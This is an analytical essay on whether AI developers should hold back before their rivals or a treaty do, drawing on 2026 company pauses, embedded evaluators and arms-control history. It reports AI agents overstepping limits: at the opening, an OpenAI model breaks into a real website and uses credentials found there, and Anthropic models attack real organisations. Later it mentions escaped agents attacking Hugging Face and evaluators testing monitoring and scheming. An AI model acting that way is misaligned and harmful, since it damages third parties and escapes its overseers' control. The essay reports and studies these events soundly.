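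OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in August, probably because they had similar faults to fix rather than because one was following the other. In an August account of tests by outside evaluators, OpenAI described an exercise in which its models were supposed to break into a simulated target without internet access. Someone had misconfigured the test, so the models could reach the internet, and the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. One model broke into the real website and used login details it found there. Anthropic's models had attacked real organisations in a similar way. OpenAI's troubles in July may have made Anthropic check its own records more carefully, but each company had enough reason to stop without the other's example.

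No competitor is known to have stopped because OpenAI paused in September. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident that led OpenAI to stop. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and Google kept releasing new Gemini 4 models. An employee at either company could reasonably have argued that OpenAI alone was responsible for fixing the problem with its agents.

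By 19 November, about seven weeks after the news that it was shelving GPT-6.1, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi reported that the new model was level with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index and three points behind it on the index from the firm Artificial Analysis. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was one point further back. OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That may be true, since nobody knows how good its models would have been without the pause, but OpenAI still had a model close to the front after losing some weeks of work.

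A rival could draw opposite conclusions from OpenAI's pause. It might decide that it can pause briefly without losing much, and do so. Or it might notice that the pause did not slow AI progress for long, since the leading models kept improving and OpenAI soon mostly caught up.

### OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators

A rival's most direct response in 2026 came after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September. Altman called the proposal a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that both men supported Amodei by the following day. Altman was clearly responding to Anthropic, but it was not yet known what he would deliver.

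Anthropic took about a month to carry out the main part of its own commitment. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had started giving METR employee-like access.

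Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control in the negotiations over what evaluators could publish, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to NDTV's version of the story, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A detail about how a company trains its model may be both valuable to a competitor and the best evidence that the model is unsafe.

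OpenAI followed on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. METR would examine misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and separately test its monitoring. Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, would look for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert its controls. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would check the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which develops ways to analyse what happens inside a model, would help monitor and debug training.

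The terms differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Access | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and roughly the internal access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits | Anthropic can't veto findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
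| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and training records. OpenAI approves the staff they may speak to | Two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
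| METR at OpenAI | Selected records and versions of the model from one training run. METR sets its own priorities within that scope | OpenAI lets assessors publish after it redacts confidential information |

Goodfire's arrangement is also different, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the help but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

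OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. An employee could ask a colleague in another team whether anything had gone wrong that week, but Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone not on the approved list, even if that person approaches them. They also can't publish what staff tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it another way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

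Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company dismissed him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's September promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The assessors' published terms support much of his complaint, though a dismissed employee may have a grievance. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) a further admission, made in a footnote, that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

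OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for such work yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships. Some evidence supports OpenAI. The investigators who looked into the Hugging Face attack that summer had only six days on site over three visits, so a four-month stay is a large change. Transluce will give its full findings, including the parts the public can't read, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can tell the public which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce also plans a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI could still reach the standard Altman described, but it hadn't by the end of November.

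Anthropic's programme isn't complete either. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, has much narrower access there than METR and needs permission to publish.

Anthropic probably caused Altman's promise, but other pressures also affected what OpenAI delivered. At the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessment. OpenAI said its programme supported the accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. California sued the company in the same week, citing 80 incidents that the state called a loss of control. The lawsuit can't explain agreements that OpenAI had already negotiated, although fear of such lawsuits might. Mowshowitz disagrees with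 ITPro and credits OpenAI with admitting evaluators when nobody was forcing it to. OpenAI had let outside investigators in before Amodei published his essay, so even without Anthropic's example it might have set up a smaller programme.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Chinese developers

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord. This extended the commitment to independent evaluation to companies that hadn't joined the exchange between Amodei and Altman. But the accord requires less of them. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could do by hiring an auditor for a short visit. Because the government arranged the accord, signing it is also weak evidence that these companies were copying a rival.

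Musk voiced strong support for Amodei's first essay, but it is hard to find a change in what xAI does. The same is true of his earlier suggestion that companies might withhold new capabilities while research continued. Supporting the essay required nothing of him, and he could have announced that xAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic.

Google has been more willing to cooperate on standards than on the pace of development. It is planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI with OpenAI and Anthropic, yet it released two more Gemini models in the week of Anthropic's stock market listing. These actions are consistent if Google thinks its safeguards are adequate. But Amodei's second proposal was that developers limit how fast they improve unchecked systems, and Google hasn't announced a slower schedule.

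Meta's executives have expressed concern without accepting a common limit. After reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, Meta's Alexandr Wang said that people must not agree to hand society over to AI. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports the remark alongside the proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI. The remark fits Wang's earlier position that alignment should limit Meta's own progress, but a competitor can't tell from it what Meta would do if that competitor stopped.

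No Chinese developer is known to have announced a matching restraint. Alibaba released its Qwen4 Max model in mid-November, though Zvi considered it well below the best models available for its price. Chinese companies had little reason to respond to either of Amodei's essays, since neither contained an offer to them. He wants to keep export controls on them, and the steps he asks developers to take are for companies in democratic countries, with talks between governments to follow.

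### The statement of 30 November

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published "People must remain in control of the future" on the same day as Amodei's second essay, and only hours after it according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. They proposed that the industry limit how much more intelligent than people AI systems may become and raise the limit as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. The first test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

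The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A lower figure means better predictions. If a model gave the correct next word a probability of one in ten every time, its perplexity would be 10. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models and is publishing its own results over time, despite their commercial value. However, companies calculate perplexity differently, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges, so a limit based on it would be easy to dispute.

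OpenAI's statement was probably more than a response to Amodei's second essay. Mowshowitz wrote on 28 November that OpenAI had already released its perplexity data, two days before Amodei's essay came out. OpenAI's leaders had also expressed similar worries earlier. Pachocki called for "extreme caution" a few days before Amodei's first essay, according to MyJoyOnline. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* describes a post in which Pachocki and Altman wanted an international body that could slow frontier development. Both companies had seen the same rapid progress and incidents, so Amodei may have influenced the timing of OpenAI's statement more than its content.

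OpenAI also didn't follow Anthropic in postponing a training run or adopting a wait before a new model helps to build the next. It proposed limits on future models instead. UA.News notes that OpenAI didn't explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, while Amodei wants regulators who can block a release. OpenAI can fairly answer that it had paused in September and received nothing in return. Altman and Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, and Anthropic could make the same complaint about OpenAI.

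Rivals also had some time to respond to Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, about five weeks before the essay. Google isn't known to have postponed a training run in response either.

### Judging from a handful of cases

People know about these cases because a company announced its restraint, an accident exposed it or the story turned out well. DuPont became a standard example because the ozone treaty succeeded. A company would leave almost no trace if it quietly postponed a release after seeing a rival do so, or if it considered following and decided against it. The known cases therefore don't give a reliable estimate of how often rivals follow, and it isn't clear whether that estimate would be too high or too low.

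The cases do suggest that rivals copy restraint more readily when they give up little by doing so. OpenAI could admit evaluators without delaying a model and choose terms that protected its secrets. Microsoft could promise not to sell facial recognition to the police because it wasn't doing so anyway. By contrast, Google's rivals had billions of dollars to gain by not copying its weapons pledge. An AI company should therefore be careful about inferring from Altman's response on evaluators that OpenAI would also stop training.

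The evidence against costly restraint is weaker than it looks, because there are so few cases. No rival is known to have made a comparable sacrifice in response to Google's weapons pledge, Anthropic's restrictions on military use, OpenAI's September pause or its shelving of GPT-6.1. Under the invented figures used earlier, a company somewhat more careful than its rivals should stop first if the chance of their following is above 12.5%. If the real chance were 12.5% and the four cases were independent, all four would still go unanswered about 59% of the time. For a much more careful company, the threshold was 36%, and at that chance all four would go unanswered about 17% of the time.

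The four cases aren't really independent either. OpenAI made two of the decisions within days of each other, with the same rivals watching. Google and Anthropic were dealing with military contracts, where a rival that refuses to follow gains a particular customer, not just a few weeks' advantage. Most importantly, none of the companies told its rivals exactly what they would have to do for it to keep holding back. DuPont's competitors did receive such a clear demand, but from their governments.

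## How often states refuse or leave treaties

Governments could use a treaty to require every developer to stop the same work at the same time, as they did with the makers of CFCs. An AI company that waits for one is betting that the states that matter will join and stay. States seldom leave treaties, but they more often refuse to join demanding ones. Some of the best-known arms control treaties have also ended in ways that the usual counts of exits omit.

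### Counting the exits

States formally left multilateral treaties (those with three or more parties) 1,547 times between 1945 and 2004, according to Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005), which counted exits from treaties registered with the United Nations. They ratified such treaties 32,021 times over the same period, or about 21 times for every exit. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member this way.

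A state is very unlikely to leave a given treaty in any one year. In most five-year periods, exits equaled between 0.5% and 1.3% of all the ratifications registered by then, or roughly 0.1% to 0.3% a year. Older treaties have had more time to lose members. Of the 265 concluded in the first five years after the Second World War, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. Exits also cluster, which Helfer takes as a sign that a few treaties turn out badly for many of their members.

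International organisations also rarely lose members. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. That is three or four a year, and fewer than one per organisation over the period. The rate has not risen recently. They estimate that states carry out only about 10% of their threats to withdraw, and that about half of the states that leave eventually rejoin. An AI company therefore shouldn't assume that a treaty is about to collapse just because a president has threatened to leave it.

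States usually withdraw to bargain, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A state is more likely to leave when its aims have moved away from those of the other members, and when it is losing power and expects less influence later. A rising power can wait and renegotiate. If the same holds for AI, the country losing power under an agreement is the most likely to leave it.

In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that withdrawals generally kill organisations. An organisation with 150 members can survive without one of them. An AI agreement would be much less likely to survive a withdrawal if only the United States and China had frontier developers, because it would not be worth keeping if either left.

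### Why the low exit rate may mislead

Helfer left out treaties between two states, and he notes that states end those much more often. Such a treaty also stops altogether when one party leaves. His count would therefore exclude the end of most of the big nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow, and of a US–China agreement on AI. It also excludes states that never joined, treaties that expired, and states that stayed in a treaty while breaking it.

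A more basic problem is that states choose which treaties to join. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" (1996). They were replying to legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that most states keep most of their promises and attributed most violations to vague terms or an inability to comply. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance is high, but argued that most treaties require states to do little more than they would have done anyway, so nobody needs to enforce them.

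A treaty's depth of cooperation is the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. Suppose the United States and China agreed never to train a model using more than a thousand times the computing power of any run either had planned. Both would comply perfectly for years, but the treaty would achieve nothing. If they instead agreed to halve their largest runs, each would be strongly tempted to cheat, and the penalty for cheating would have to grow with the temptation.

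The exit rate of 0.1% to 0.3% a year comes from thousands of agreements on matters such as trade, copyright and labour standards, so it is weak evidence of how often countries would leave a treaty that required them to give up a military or commercial lead. The history of demanding treaties is a better guide, though there are too few of them to calculate a reliable rate.

### States that refused to join

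The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions between 2008 and 2012. In July 1997, before the text was final, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

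The Kyoto Protocol could take effect without the United States because of how its negotiators had set the threshold for entry into force. It needed 55 ratifications, including enough rich countries to account for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36% of those emissions, so the others could reach the threshold without it, but only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in November 2004, months after the European Union had agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol took effect in February 2005. Its members then limited their emissions while the world's largest emitter had no obligation to do so. Canada, far above its target, gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011 and left a year later.

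The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. This rule protects each of them from giving up tests while a rival continues, but it also gives each of them a veto. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small tests, and worried that the American arsenal would become unreliable without testing. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. At the end of 2025, the treaty still lacked ratification by nine of the 44 states, including Russia.

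The test ban has nevertheless had some effect. Its members have built most of a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. No other state announced a nuclear test between June 1998 and the end of 2025, although the main restraint on those states was their own national moratoria. A company waiting for an AI treaty could similarly see a text, a monitoring system and wide support but still no binding limit nearly thirty years later.

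The convention banning anti-personnel landmines took effect in March 1999, after forty states had ratified it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and both Koreas stayed out. The US government had wanted an exception for mines on the Korean peninsula, but the other negotiators refused. More than 160 states eventually joined, and their disapproval made it harder even for countries outside the convention to sell the mines or defend them in public. But most members had little need for landmines, and the convention came under serious strain only when members bordering Russia began to fear an invasion.

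### States that left

The best-known withdrawals of this century differ a good deal in their causes and effects.

| Who left | Notice and exit | Stated reason | What others did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Notice on 13 December 2001, exit on 13 June 2002 | It wanted defences against missiles from smaller hostile states | Russia abandoned an arms reduction treaty, START II, the next day |
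| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | Announced on 10 January 2003, with three months' notice required | American threats and pressure from nuclear inspectors | Five countries opened talks with it that August, and the UN imposed sanctions after its first nuclear test in 2006 |
| United States, Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Notice on 2 February 2019, exit on 2 August 2019 | Russia had built a banned missile | Russia suspended the treaty too |
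| United States, Paris Agreement | Notice on 4 November 2019, exit on 4 November 2020 | The burden on the American economy was unfair | No other state left, and the United States rejoined in February 2021 |
| United States, Paris Agreement again | Notice on 27 January 2025, exit on 27 January 2026 | Much the same | No other state had left by the time the exit took effect |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, landmine ban | Notice between June and August 2025, exits between December 2025 and February 2026 | The military threat from Russia | Ukraine said it was suspending the ban, while Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in |

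The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles, because a country with good defences might feel safe enough to attack first. The United States withdrew legally, under an exit clause much like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Helfer notes that most arms control treaties set similar conditions for withdrawal but let the departing state judge whether they are met.

Russia's immediate reaction was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake, and in May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, he signed a new treaty with Bush that limited both countries' deployed warheads. Russia also abandoned START II, but that treaty had not come into force. In 2018, however, Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defences. The harm from the withdrawal, which would have seemed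 very small in 2003, looked considerably greater by then, though it is hard to know how many of those weapons Russia would have built anyway.

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites until 2001, when the treaty's inspection period ended. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, which Russia denied. The treaty therefore worked best during the inspections and failed some years after they ended, though a country determined to have the missile might have evaded inspections too. The United States eventually left the treaty and within three weeks tested a missile that it had banned. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but withdrew the offer in August 2025.

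North Korea had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty's safeguards for years before it withdrew, so its withdrawal was mostly a formality. It joined the treaty in 1985, announced in 1993 that it was leaving, and suspended that decision one day before it would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice, but many governments rejected that interpretation. The treaty's members have never formally agreed on whether North Korea is still one of them. No other state left in the following two decades, which fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's finding that one withdrawal doesn't usually lead to others.

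The five states that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026 did so together and for the same reason. Russia had used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and the five governments thought they might soon need mines to slow a Russian advance. The convention requires six months' notice and, as Helfer observes, a full explanation of the reasons. A state at war when the six months end cannot leave until the war is over. The five were still at peace and could leave, but Ukraine could not withdraw in time to use mines legally. It instead announced a suspension, which the convention does not provide for.

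This is probably the most worrying case for an AI company. States that had sincerely given up a weapon took it back when faced with a dangerous neighbour that had never joined the treaty. An AI treaty that China or the United States refused to sign could lose its other members in the same way.

The Paris Agreement has a different weakness. Each country chooses its own climate target and has no legal duty to meet it, so the United States lost little by being a member and could leave and return without much trouble. The first exit was slow because a member could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. President Trump announced the withdrawal in June 2017, and it took effect the day after he lost the 2020 election. President Biden signed the document to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a member again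 thirty days later. A foreign government dealing with the United States has to consider what the next president will do, and so does an American company hoping a treaty will restrain its rivals for a decade.

### Treaties that run out

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It took effect in 2011 for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Neither side withdrew, but Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and stopped exchanging data. No treaty replaced New START when it expired, so the two largest nuclear arsenals no longer had a binding limit.

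A count of withdrawals would leave out this case, although the result was the same as if one party had left. A treaty of unlimited duration continues until a government decides to end it, but one with an end date lapses unless both governments agree to extend it. An AI agreement with an end date would be easier to sign, since nobody can say what a sensible limit on training would be in ten years. But the two sides might be on very bad terms when they had to renew it.

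### What makes a treaty hold

There is no world government to force states to keep their promises, so a lasting treaty has to give each member its own reasons to stay. The economist Scott Barrett calls such a treaty self-enforcing. In "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994) and later work, he asked how many countries would join one and stay in it.

In a model with 100 identical countries, each country that cuts its pollution pays 3.5, and every country, itself included, gains 1. No country would cut alone, because it would lose 2.5. If four countries cut together, each gains 4 and pays 3.5. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then be paying 3.5 to gain 3, so they would stop too and the leaver would lose the benefit. A fifth country would do better outside the treaty, where it would get 4 and pay nothing, than inside it, where it would get 5 and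 pay 3.5. The treaty therefore stops at four members, though every country would be 96.5 better off if all 100 took part than if none did.

More generally, if the cost is c and the benefit to each country is b, the number of members is c/b, rounded up to a whole number. If the cost were 59.5, sixty countries would join, but full cooperation would then be worth only 40.5 to each. Barrett concluded that treaties tend to attract many members when there is fairly little to gain, and few when there is a great deal. Downs and colleagues had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

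Free-riding is a smaller problem for AI because very few countries have frontier developers. In a model with only two countries, where both benefit from cooperating, neither can free-ride because each stops cooperating as soon as the other does. But this only works if a country can quickly detect its rival's cheating and recover from it. A country whose rival had secretly trained models for a year might be unable to catch up. Verification therefore matters more in an AI treaty than in a pollution treaty, where a year of cheating does limited damage.

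Negotiators can also change the incentives by setting a threshold for entry into force, so that no state has to act until enough others have committed. If the threshold is low, willing states can go ahead without their main rival, as with the Kyoto Protocol, but a very high one may leave every state waiting, as with the test ban treaty.

Treaty members can make it costly for other states to stay out. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a producer in a country that refused to join would lose customers abroad. A trade restriction works only if members control something outsiders want and are prepared to lose some trade themselves.

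They can also compensate reluctant states for joining. One of Barrett's favourite examples is the fur seal treaty of 1911 between the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada. Hunting seals at sea was destroying the herds. The United States and Russia owned most of the islands where the seals bred, so they had the most to gain from a ban, while Japan and Canada would lose their hunting fleets. The United States and Russia each agreed to give Japan and Canada 15% of the skins they took on land. The members also banned imports of skins from seals killed at sea. The herds recovered, and the treaty lasted until Japan left in 1941, complaining that the seals were eating its fish.

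Helfer argues that making a treaty easy to leave encourages more states to join, and may persuade them to accept stricter limits, because they can leave if it turns out badly. But easy exit also gives them less reason to invest in complying, since their partners may soon leave. A government would probably refuse an AI treaty it could never leave. It might accept one that required six months' notice, with inspections continuing throughout, so that its rival couldn't use the notice period to get ahead.

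### What an AI company would be waiting for

No treaty limits the training of frontier models, and no government is known to have proposed a text for one. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but that treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It leaves out national security, and states can choose how to apply it to private companies.

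Talks between the United States and China matter more to frontier developers, and they have moved faster than many people expected. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

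An incident channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a Chinese power company instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. But The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks whether the agreement defines an incident and "who sits at each end". It also quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Shared testing methods would help a company decide whether to release a model, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to wait.

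Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding in which President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new agreement appeared in none of the written statements released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations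 count as major.

This agreement is shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues. Neither army is likely to want a machine to start a war on its own, so both can promise to prevent that without changing much. The agreement could still be a sensible start, because the officials who settled it will know whom to contact about harder questions.

There is little sign yet of a deeper agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including those Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that competition would continue and American developers needed to keep their lead. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the summit included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough.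 They were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

In the United States, the closest thing to a common commitment is the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on what a company's models can do, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from both. The accord does not establish a common auditor or testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, which governments might later write into law.

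Six companies signed Trump's "super intelligence" accord, while the heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but any of the six could legally ignore it at any time without giving notice. It covers how companies check their models but doesn't limit how fast they train them, so it does little directly for a company waiting for its rivals to slow down. It could help indirectly if the auditors later verified a pause.

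### Chips and verification

A treaty that limited AI training would have one advantage over most arms control because a small number of suppliers make the essential equipment. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year pause that relies on this. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Customers could keep using AI during the pause. Governments would register existing training chips and check that nobody was using them for new models.

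Fithian thinks cheating would be hard to hide. He estimates that OpenAI needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train GPT-6 Astra, and says all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic were much less confident about detecting training runs. The disagreement depends partly on how large a run inspectors need to detect. They could probably find a project as large as Astra's, but over ten years researchers might learn to build an equally dangerous model with far fewer chips. Fithian also acknowledges that the tools for checking existing chips are still being developed.

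The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, but that each will do so only if it can verify that the other has. Fithian thinks that if one of them refused, the other countries in the supply chain could slow it down a lot but would struggle to stop it. Holliday suggests that a temporary American pause might get China interested.

Chips could also serve as the trade measure in a self-enforcing treaty, since members could sell them to one another and refuse to sell them to anyone else. But the United States already denies China its best chips, so China would lose little more by refusing to sign, unless Washington offered to relax the controls in return. Amodei wants to keep the controls during negotiations. This would preserve the American lead and give Washington something to bargain with, but it would give China no immediate reward for cooperating. China also seems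 to want the available chips less than it did. Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced model it can buy under licence, because it is trying to develop its own chips.

### Whether treaties or promises are more fragile

Many people would conclude from this record that a company can't wait for a treaty. New START was fairly quick, but it still took about 22 months from the start of talks to its entry into force. The INF Treaty took more than six years. In both cases the two governments had satellites that could count missiles and decades of experience negotiating over them. A developer with a four-month lead would lose it well before a treaty negotiated at New START's pace took effect. If a company estimates that a verified US–China limit on training has a 10% chance of taking effect in any one year, that implies a 73% chance of having no such limit after three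 years.

Companies' unilateral promises have usually been weaker still. Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons lasted nearly seven years, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators, but the terms it published nine weeks later promised less. The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about thirty years, and New START lasted fifteen, though Russia stopped honouring parts of it after twelve. The United States had to give Russia six months' notice before leaving the ABM and INF treaties, whereas a company can usually drop a promise on the day it publishes a new policy.

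This comparison is somewhat biased in favor of treaties. Negotiators spend years discarding terms that nobody would keep, so the agreements that take effect are the ones states are more likely to honor. Broken corporate promises also attract more attention than kept ones. But the gap is large, and understandably so, because a government that leaves a treaty has to answer to other governments, while a company that abandons its own policy may only have to answer to a few journalists and worried employees.

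A company needs to know when a commitment starts as well as how long it lasts. If the most dangerous period is 2027 and 2028, a treaty that takes effect in 2030 and holds for thirty years comes too late, while a promise that begins now and lasts two and a half years would cover that whole period. Someone who expects the danger to build slowly over decades has much more reason to prefer the treaty. Few people who worry about AI are confident enough about the timing to rely on only the treaty or only the promise.

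Companies could commit to holding back before governments reach an agreement. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, David Krueger, a keynote speaker at the protests for an AI pause, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and then everyone else. The risk is that if a company will stop only when every other frontier developer stops, it sets the same threshold as the test-ban treaty, and Meta or xAI could block the pause for decades. A company could instead follow the Kyoto Protocol's approach and promise to stop once developers with, say, two thirds of the world's frontier computing power had agreed to do so.

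AI companies could copy treaty exit clauses. Members of the landmine ban must give six months' notice, with a full explanation, before they leave. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise to do the same, publicly, before weakening a safety commitment. Rivals and lawmakers would then have time to respond before the change took effect, and six months is longer than most developers' leads over their rivals.

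## What followed when states held back before any treaty

Some governments have given up weapons, or stopped testing them, before any treaty required it. In the best-known case, President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. Supporters of unilateral restraint cite this case because a treaty banning these weapons followed within two and a half years, while opponents cite it because the Soviet Union signed that treaty and secretly expanded its own programme into the largest in history.

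### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. In February 1970 he extended this to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. His order to officials, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (published by the Office of the Historian), separated the chemical and biological programmes and kept a chemical arsenal for retaliation.

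The United States gave up little that it needed when it renounced biological weapons. Bidgood and Revill (2026) recount in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, that tests on land and at sea had convinced the army it could carry out large-scale biological attacks. But Nixon's science advisers found the weapons slow to act, unpredictable and quick to spoil in storage, and the country already had a nuclear deterrent. Biological weapons were more attractive to countries without nuclear weapons, and the CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries could probably make some biological or chemical weapons. The United States therefore had a selfish reason to discourage everyone from developing biological weapons. It also wanted to quiet protests over its use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

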